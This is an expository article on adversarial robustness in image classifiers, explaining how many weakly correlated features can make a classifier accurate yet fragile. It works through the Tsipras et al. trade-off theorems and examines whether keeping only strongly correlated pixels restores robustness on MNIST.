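# Weakly correlated features and adversarial vulnerability: does keeping only the strongly correlated features restore robustness?

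## What are weakly correlated features, and what is claimed about them?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture as a list of pixel values and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". A change too faint for a person to notice can often switch the label.

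One well-known explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that models rely on weakly correlated features, inputs that each predict the label barely better than chance but that a model can combine into a very accurate prediction. An attacker can then reverse that prediction by shifting all of them slightly in the wrong direction. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a mathematical model of this and derived from it a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They also reported that a simple classifier was robust without special training when it saw only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, which suggests that removing weakly correlated features might restore robustness.

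The problem is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. They add that in 2004 other researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues found that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a deep network's prediction. The same altered image often fooled other networks, even ones with a different design or different training data.

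### The attacker's budget and the two accuracies

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a cat, so any claim of robustness needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm is the rule for measuring the size of that change. The budget limits the largest change to any one input value in an ℓ∞ attack, the Euclidean length of the whole change in an ℓ2 attack, the sum of the absolute changes in an ℓ1 attack, and the number of input values changed in an ℓ0 attack.

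These rules can give very different sizes for the same change. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Moving every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in all four. The ℓ∞ budget therefore suits an attack that changes every input value a little, like the one in the theorems of Tsipras and colleagues.

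Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change the budget allows. Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its standard accuracy was 92.2%, but its robust accuracy was 0.99% under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

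The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and S the set of perturbations δ within the budget. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the loss that results (the outer minimum). In practice the trainer approximates the attacker with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. Training on the resulting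 images gave Mądry and colleagues networks that kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation has an exact formula. Finding it for a large deep network usually takes too much computation, so researchers run an attack and measure the fraction of images the network still classifies correctly. That fraction is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack can lower it.

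Many defences have seemed robust because they were tested against weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attack needs but leaves the model vulnerable. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry's adversarial training withstood attack, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

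Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way, and just dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack far more effective.

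Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs. The easiest to check is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers for reading ballots, reports an example. One attack could change every pixel by the full range from black to white, yet the network still scored 16% when it should have scored 0%.

In response, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model, so masking gradients does not block it. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but two it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The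 drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that attack sets like it still overestimate the robustness of defences that combine several models. Robustness figures for deep networks deserve a good deal of suspicion when they rest on one weak attack.

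### Correlation and signal size

A feature is any number computed from the input, such as the value of a single pixel, the activation of a neuron inside a network, or some function of the whole image. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Two quantities describe how a feature x relates to the label, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

A feature's correlation with the label is how reliably the feature, scaled to unit variance, varies with y. Its magnitude runs from 0 to 1 and has no units. Signal size, |E[yx]|, is the magnitude of the average product of label and feature. It is in the feature's own units, so it can be compared directly with ε. With balanced classes, signal size equals the magnitude of the correlation times the feature's standard deviation, so a feature that hardly varies can have a perfect correlation and a tiny signal.

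A feature's correlation with the label doesn't determine how robust it is to attack. In an invented example, feature A always equals 0.01 times the label, while feature B is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 60% of the time. An attacker who can change either feature by at most 0.02 can flip the sign of A but not of B.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 1 | 0.2 |
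| Signal size | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Standard accuracy, used alone | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.02, used alone | 0% | 60% |

Feature A is a perfect predictor, but an attacker who can shift a feature by 0.02 can flip its sign by turning every +0.01 into −0.01. The same shift only moves Feature B, a poor predictor, from +1 to +0.98, which doesn't change its sign.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that separates the two effects for any linear feature. For a single input with standard deviation σ it reduces to

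$$\text{correlation under attack} = \text{correlation} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

For feature A this gives 1 − 0.02/0.01 = −1, a perfect correlation with the wrong label. For feature B it gives 0.2 − 0.02/1 = 0.18. The first term depends on how well the feature predicts the label, and the second on how large the budget is relative to the feature's natural variation.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

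Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the definitions that most later work builds on. They take a feature to be a function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label at least that much:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if it keeps a correlation of at least γ when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

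$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ, even zero. Feature A fits this description exactly, while feature B is a robust feature with γ = 0.18. Both conditions concern averages, so a robust feature can still point the wrong way on plenty of individual images. (With more than two classes the wording shifts a little. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a feature is non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.)

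The fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues describe are individually close to useless, while Ilyas and colleagues call their non-robust features "highly predictive, yet brittle". The two kinds are easy to confuse because the papers share several authors and the Ilyas paper builds on the Tsipras paper.

They are connected because a feature may be any function of the image, so the average of a thousand weak pixels is itself one feature, and it can be highly predictive. Goh tested this on CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Among the main directions along which those images vary, he found that the fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust under ℓ2 attacks, and that no single direction was both useful and non-robust. When he combined the non-robust directions, giving each the sign that matched the label, the resulting feature was both useful and non-robust.

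This shows that weak features can combine into a strong fragile one, but not that every strong fragile feature is made that way. Feature A isn't, because it is a single number. Goh also found a flaw in the definition, which can count a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their response, but said that their experiments on real classifiers rule the case out.

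### How tiny changes add up

The idea that many negligible changes can add up to a large one predates both papers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a model needs no exotic non-linear behaviour to be vulnerable, because a plain linear one will do. Such a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An ℓ∞ attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign (or against it, to lower the score). If the weights have average size m, the score shifts by

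$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The shift grows in proportion to n even though the budget ε stays fixed. With enough inputs, changes that are individually invisible can together outweigh the image's actual content.

The shift is large because the attacker coordinates the changes to the inputs. If the attacker moved each input up or down by ε at random, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 28 times smaller than the coordinated shift.

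The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. Adversarial changes with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

It is less clear how far this explains deep networks. The one-step version of the attack damages them badly, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as evidence that they too are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that the networks were *more* non-linear along the attack direction than along random directions. This undercuts the claim that deep networks are nearly linear, but the arithmetic for linear models still holds, and small contributions could still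 add up inside a non-linear network.

Goodfellow's argument also takes the weights as given, without explaining why a model would put weight on hundreds of inputs that hardly matter. Tsipras and colleagues explained that ordinary training rewards using any feature even slightly correlated with the label, so an accurate model will tend to use them all.

### The three claims

From this come three claims, which people often accept or reject as a package although each could fail without the others.

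The first claim is that weak features cause the vulnerability. Feature B shows that weakness alone isn't enough. A classifier that adds up 101 independent copies of it has a standard accuracy of about 98% and a robust accuracy of about 97% at ε = 0.02, because the copies' signal is ten times the budget. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues are fragile because their signal is at most half the budget. Fragile features also need not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which fool a model without directly using any non-robust feature of the data.

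The second claim is that making a model robust therefore lowers its accuracy. If the last few points of accuracy come only from features that an attacker can reverse, a robust model must lose those points. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for their own artificial data. Beyond that data, they wrote only that the two goals "might be fundamentally at odds". Vassilev and colleagues later used stronger wording, citing the paper, among others, for an "inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy".

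The third, practical claim is that keeping only the strong features and training in the ordinary way restores robustness. The evidence from Tsipras and colleagues is a linear classifier on two MNIST digits, and they presented it as a first step that might be useful "in certain settings". The result depends heavily on how "strong" is defined. In that experiment, they use "correlation" to mean |E[yx]|, the size of the signal, and compare it with ε. Filtering features A and B by this measure, with a threshold of 0.02, keeps B and removes A. Filtering them by actual correlation, with a threshold of, say, 0.5, removes B and keeps only A, which the attacker can flip at will.

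## How can many weak features make a classifier both accurate and fragile?

The model that Tsipras and colleagues built has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₁ equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The d weak features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and variance 1:

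$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Each weak feature has a small signal size, η, so its bell curves for the two classes overlap almost completely.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a weak feature averages +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Guessing the label from its sign is right 51.2% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

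### Averaging raises the correlation but not the signal

A classifier can do much better than 95% by ignoring the strong feature and averaging the weak ones. The average still has mean 0.03y, but most of the noise cancels, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

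An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, twice the signal, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. Each change is only 6% of the feature's standard deviation, but the changes all go in the same direction, so the average also moves by 0.06. The mean of the average is now −0.03y, three of the average's standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier is right 0.13% of the time.

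| | Strong feature | One weak feature | Average of 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Signal size | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Standard accuracy, used alone | 95% | 51.2% | 99.87% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06, used alone | 95% | 48.8% | 0.13% |

The average is more strongly correlated with the label than the strong feature is, but its signal is only 0.03, and the attacker can shift it by 0.06. So a filter that ranked these three features by correlation would put the most fragile one first. This matters for any method that selects features computed inside a network, since those features can be such averages.

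The accuracy of the average depends only on η√d, so the features can be arbitrarily weak if there are enough of them. With a million features, a signal of 0.003 gives the same 99.87%, and a budget of 0.006 reverses it. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira et al., 2023) give a more extreme version in which the weak features have means of 10y/√d. Their average is ten standard deviations from zero, and a budget of 20/√d moves it to ten standard deviations on the other side.

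### Why no classifier can escape in this model

So far this only shows that one particular classifier is fragile. Someone might hope that a cleverer one, perhaps a deep network with unlimited training data, could use the weak features for accuracy and fall back on the strong feature when under attack. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this data, then against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η

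$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof uses only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This shifts the mean of each feature's normal distribution from ηy to −ηy, giving the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. No test on the weak features can then distinguish an attacked example of one class from an unattacked example of the other.

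An example is "split" if its strong feature indicates one class while its weak features come from the distribution of the other. In ordinary data, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, so 5% of examples are split, and for these the weak features indicate the correct class. After the attack, 95% of examples are split, and the strong feature is nearly always correct for them. The classifier cannot distinguish attacked split examples from ordinary ones, so it must use the same rule for both.

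Let e be the share of split examples on which the classifier sides with the strong feature. Let e′ be the share of the other examples on which it goes against both kinds of feature, which is nearly always a bad idea. Then

$$\text{standard error} = (1-p)\,e + p\,e' \qquad\quad \text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,e + (1-p)\,e'$$

Since p is at least one half, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which is the theorem. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on 1% of the data. Split examples make up 5% of the data, so the classifier can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

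More data wouldn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself. It affects even the most accurate classifier possible, one built with exact knowledge of that distribution. The argument doesn't establish whether real data resemble this model.

### How an attack turns into a penalty on the weights

The theorem leaves open which classifier training will actually find. For linear classifiers there is an exact answer. A linear classifier predicts the sign of a score w·x + b, and multiplying that score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Under the worst ℓ∞ attack, which moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, the margin becomes

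$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta) + b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x + b) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values. Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no search for attacks. It is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues had already derived this for logistic regression, where the adversarial loss becomes

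$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x + b)}\big)\Big]$$

This resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss and tends to drive many weights to exactly zero. But unlike an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, the adversarial penalty is inside the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so it can disappear once the classifier's margins are large enough.

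The formula gives a simple account for each feature. A weak feature with weight w > 0 adds wη to the margin on average, and the attacker takes back wε, so the net contribution is

$$w\,(\eta - \varepsilon)$$

If ε is greater than η, the feature lowers the average margin under attack and adds noise, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero. If ε is less than η, the feature still helps. (The printed proof in Tsipras and colleagues has 2η − ε at this step, which would put the cut-off at 2η instead of η. This looks like a mistake, but the theorem still holds because it assumes ε ≥ 2η.) The strong feature has a signal of 0.9, so a budget of 0.06 hardly affects it.

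Theorem 2.2 in the same paper compares ordinary and adversarial training of a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for examples with a margin of at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The result holds when η is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975 and the weights have unit length. Ordinary training on the full distribution then gives standard accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1% at ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature, with standard and robust accuracy both equal to p for any ε below 1.

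Ordinary training prefers the weak features because the strong one is sometimes wrong. Since the weak features are interchangeable, the best classifier gives them equal weights, and their combined signal is then at least four standard deviations from zero. Putting all the weight on them gives a loss below 0.0004. A classifier that gave the strong feature more weight than the weak ones combined would lose more than that just on the examples, at least 2.5% of the total, where the strong feature is wrong. So the weak features outweigh the strong one, and an attacker who reverses them controls the output. (With 10,000 features the theorem needs η ≥ 0.04, slightly more than the 0.03 used here, but 0.03 leads to the same collapse.)

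The cut-off at ε = η applies to any classifier, not just to support vector machines or linear classifiers. An attacker with a budget of at least η can subtract ηy from each weak feature. Every weak feature then has mean zero whatever the label, so it carries no information about the label, and no classifier can do better than one that uses only the strong feature. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 95% once the budget reaches 0.03.

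When features differ in signal size, the best robust classifier discards those with signals below the attacker's budget, ε, and gives the weaker of the remaining features relatively less weight. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes whose features all follow normal distributions with equal variance. Without an attacker, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its signal. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, they proved, the best linear classifier first shrinks each signal toward zero by ε, and ignores features whose signals are no larger than ε in magnitude. For example, three features with signals of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 would normally get weights in those proportions. With ε = 0.04, the weights become proportional to 0.06, 0.01 and 0, so the second feature's weight falls from half of the first's to a sixth.

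*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that the best robust classifier of any kind is linear for two equally common, normally distributed classes, so considering only linear classifiers does not exclude a better one.

### What happens when weak features are removed

Adversarial training thus performs a kind of feature selection in this model. Would selecting the features by hand work equally well? Tsipras and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits, and in the model itself one can calculate the answer.

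Keep the strong feature and k of the weak ones, and train without an attacker. Probability theory gives the most accurate way to combine them. The strong feature counts for ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.94 in favour of the class it indicates, each weak feature counts for 2η times its value, and the classifier predicts the sign of the total:

$$\text{score} = 2.94\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1) + 0.06\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{k+1})$$

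Because the classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, a shift of 0.06 in that feature has no effect, and the attacker has to work through the weak ones. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = η√k and t = 2.94/(2η√k), the two accuracies are

$$\text{standard} = 0.95\,\Phi(s+t) + 0.05\,\Phi(s-t) \qquad \text{robust} = 0.95\,\Phi(t-s) + 0.05\,\Phi(-s-t)$$

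The second formula is for ε = 2η, where the attack changes s to −s. The results below include the limit that Theorem 2.1 sets for each level of standard accuracy.

| Weak features kept (k) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 | Limit from Theorem 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 69.1% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 98.3% | 21.6% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.58% | 1% |

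Here, removing 99% of the weak features raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95% without adversarial training, but lowers standard accuracy by five percentage points.

The size of the weak features' combined vote explains the pattern. With 100 weak features, the vote for the right class averages 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it almost never outweighs the strong feature's 2.94, and the weak features neither help nor hurt. With 1,000, the vote averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and it sometimes outweighs the strong feature. With 10,000, it averages 18, and the strong feature hardly matters.

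Going from 100 to 1,000 weak features raises standard accuracy by only 0.8 points and lowers robust accuracy by 26 points. Weak features are useful only if they can outweigh the strong feature when it is wrong, which happens on 5% of examples. But this also lets an attacker use them to outweigh the strong feature on the 95% of examples where it is right. The ratio of these percentages, 19 to 1, is the factor in Theorem 2.1.

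(A purely linear classifier, which uses the value of the strong feature and not just its sign, does slightly worse. The attacker can then also shave 6% off the strong feature's vote, and robust accuracy at k = 1,000 falls to about 66%.)

All of this depends on the data containing a strong feature. Suppose it contained only the weak features, with the same budget of 0.06. A classifier that averaged 10,000 of them would have the same 99.87% standard and 0.13% robust accuracy as before. Keeping 1,000 would give 83% and 17%, and keeping 100 would give 62% and 38%. Robust accuracy rises as features are removed, but only because the classifier gets closer to random guessing, and it never passes 50%. In the full model, robust accuracy is also limited by how reliable the strong feature is. If p were 0.6, keeping only the strong feature would give a classifier that was right 60% of the time, with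 or without an attacker.

### When weak features make a classifier more robust

If the attacker's budget is reduced to ε = 0.01, a third of the weak features' signal, the attack can only lower their mean from 0.03 to 0.02, so the weak features still favour the right class. The best robust classifier gives each one a weight of 2(η − ε) = 0.04 instead of 0.06, in line with the rule of Dobriban and colleagues. Accuracy now increases with k, whether or not there is an attack.

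| Weak features kept (k) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Removing the weak features would now lower robust accuracy from 99.2% to 95%, and standard accuracy by about as much. The features still have a correlation of 0.03, and only the attacker has changed. As with feature B, whether they help depends on the size of their signal relative to the attacker's budget.

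Ordinary training can still be vulnerable when the budget is below the signal. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary weights do almost as well as the robust ones, with 99.1% robust accuracy using all 10,000 weak features. At ε = 0.02, they give only 92.0%, which is worse than using the strong feature alone, because they put too much weight on the weak features for an attack of that size. Reducing each weak feature's weight to a third of its ordinary value, following the η − ε rule, raises robust accuracy to 96.0% while standard accuracy stays at 99.7%. So over a range of budgets, the weak features are worth keeping but need smaller weights. A method that can only keep or drop features before ordinary training can't make this adjustment.

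Rescaling the features also changes how robust the classifier is, even if the attacker's budget stays the same. If every weak feature is multiplied by 10, as when a length is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, each feature's correlation with the label is still 0.03, and the average of 10,000 is still right 99.87% of the time. But the signal is now 0.3, so a budget of 0.06 removes only a fifth of it, and the average keeps 99.2% robust accuracy. Shrinking the strong feature to ±0.05 would make it as easy to flip as feature A.

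In the original model, every weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, so its correlation and signal size are almost the same number. This makes it easy to mistake an effect of small signals for an effect of weak correlation. Tsipras and colleagues mention an earlier theoretical model, by Fawzi and colleagues, in which the fragile features have small magnitudes, not weak correlations.

### Why one attack fools many classifiers

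In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial examples should transfer between classifiers, as Szegedy and colleagues observed with neural networks. Any classifier with accuracy well above 95% has to rely on the weak features, however it was trained, so shifting all those features towards the wrong class will fool it. The attacker needs to know the label and the direction in which each feature varies with it, but nothing about the classifier.

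The proof of Theorem 2.1 quantifies this, because it uses the same attack against every classifier. Any classifier with 99% standard accuracy misclassifies at least 81% of the attacked examples, so any two such classifiers must be wrong together on at least 62% of them. Since there are only two classes, they give those examples the same wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for real networks, suggesting that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, whose weights vary little between good samples of the data. To test this, they made adversarial MNIST digits for a deep network and ran two simpler models on them. On digits that both the deep network and a linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored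 patterns and is far from linear, agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. Random agreement among nine wrong answers would be about 11%, so even the non-linear model matched the deep network far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

Later theory supports the idea for simple models. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that when linear classifiers are trained on independent samples from the same distribution, small changes in the same directions will, with high probability, fool them all. They extended the result to large classes of two-layer networks and found that directions that fool these networks also fool linear classifiers, though the reverse need not hold.

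In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues studied an attack much like the one in the model. It moves each input along the difference between the two classes' average examples, without using any classifier. They proved that under certain conditions on the data this attack fools any accurate linear classifier, and showed that it can fool quadratic ones too.

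But they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, so two classifiers can both be fragile without being fooled by the same examples. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this cannot happen to highly accurate classifiers, because they can exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak features. Real data may allow several ways to reach high accuracy, and an attack that fools one classifier need not fool another that relies on different features.

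## Does keeping only strongly correlated inputs make a linear classifier robust?

On real images, the main evidence that feature selection restores robustness is one small experiment on handwritten digits. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. They reported the results in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, an early version of their trade-off paper. Later versions moved the experiment to an appendix and made some important changes to the wording and numbers.

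Each classifier had one weight for each of the 784 pixels, plus a constant. Ordinary training ran for 100 passes over the data with the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic regression loss. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by signal size, |E[yx]|. When the two digits are equally common, this is half the difference between a pixel's average brightness in 7s and its average brightness in 5s. A pixel whose signal equals the attacker's budget of 0.2 therefore differs in average brightness by 0.4 between the two digits, which is a lot for a single pixel.

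The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no signal, including some in the background. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a cut-off that depended on ε, much as the η − ε rule predicts. Tsipras and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on only the top-ranked pixels, varying how many they kept. Beyond a certain number, adding pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few of these pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

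### The numbers in the table

The final version of the paper has these figures for the two classifiers that saw every pixel:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 98.38% | 94.05% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 92.10% | 70.05% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 13.69% | 76.05% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 14.95% | 74.65% |
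| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 41.08 | 13.69 |

The figures for adversarial training can't all be right. The reported robust accuracy is 74.65% and the standard accuracy is 70.05%, but robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy on the same images, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged.

In the early version, the two standard test accuracies are swapped, with 70.05% for ordinary training and 92.10% for adversarial training. This removes the impossibility, but ordinary training would then score 98.38% on training images and 70.05% on test images. That 28-point gap is very hard to believe for a linear classifier with 785 parameters and more than 11,000 training images, especially since the robust accuracies on training and test images differ by less than 1.5 points for both classifiers.

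My best guess is that 92.10% belongs to the adversarially trained classifier, as in the early version, and that 70.05% should have been a figure in the high nineties.

 This is only an inference from the pattern of the numbers.

A smaller oddity is that the figure 13.69 appears both as a robust accuracy and as a norm, so one of the two may be a copying error. Also, the MNIST test set contains 1,920 fives and sevens, and no whole number of images out of 1,920 comes to 92.10% or 74.65%, so the test figures may come from sampled batches. But sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce the impossible result, because with about 2,000 images it would typically shift the difference between two accuracies by only about one percentage point.

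The robust accuracies are the same in both versions, and the gap between roughly 15% and 75% is large enough that small errors would not erase it. The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy is much less certain. Standard accuracy falls by about four points on the training images, but on the test images it falls by 22 points in one version and rises by 22 in the other.

### Can selection really beat adversarial training?

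The table has no figures for the classifiers trained on selected pixels, so the claim that they outperformed adversarial training is supported only by a plot and one sentence. In the early version of that sentence, Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that selection could "achieve similar performance to adversarial training", and in the final version they wrote that it did better.

The theory predicts similar performance. Better performance is puzzling, because adversarial training could produce any classifier that selection could. A classifier that uses 50 pixels is a 784-pixel classifier with the other 734 weights set to zero. A linear model's worst-case loss also has an exact formula, which subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from each margin, so training doesn't have to rely on an attack that may be too weak. (The formula is exact if the attacker may push pixels below 0 or above 1. If not, it overstates the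 attack, since a black pixel can only get brighter.) Fully minimizing the worst-case loss on the training images would make it at least as low as that of any pixel-selected classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues didn't explain the result, so the following explanations are reasoning rather than findings. The sample, the optimization or the loss itself could keep the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss from having the highest robust accuracy on test images.

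The finite sample probably explains little of selection's advantage over adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier had 76.05% robust accuracy on training images and 74.65% on test images, so overfitting lowered its accuracy by about 1.4 points. Picking the best point on a curve of test results would give selection another small advantage. Together, these effects could explain a small lead but not a large one.

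Training may not have reached the best weights. The adversarial loss of a linear classifier is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum, but 100 passes may be too few. The loss also has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, and gradient descent tends to step back and forth across it without settling, whereas selection sets the unwanted weights to exactly zero. However, the plot of the adversarially trained classifier's weights already had none visible below the cut-off, so any that remained must have been small.

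The loss seems the most likely cause. Training minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of errors, and a classifier can have a lower loss but make more errors. Suppose classifier P gets 90% of attacked images right with a margin of 0.1 and the rest wrong by 4, while classifier Q gets 80% right with a margin of 1 and the rest wrong by 0.5. Their average logistic losses are 0.98 and 0.45, so training favors Q even though P has the higher robust accuracy. This mismatch matters most when many images are on the wrong side of the boundary, as about a quarter of the training images were under attack.

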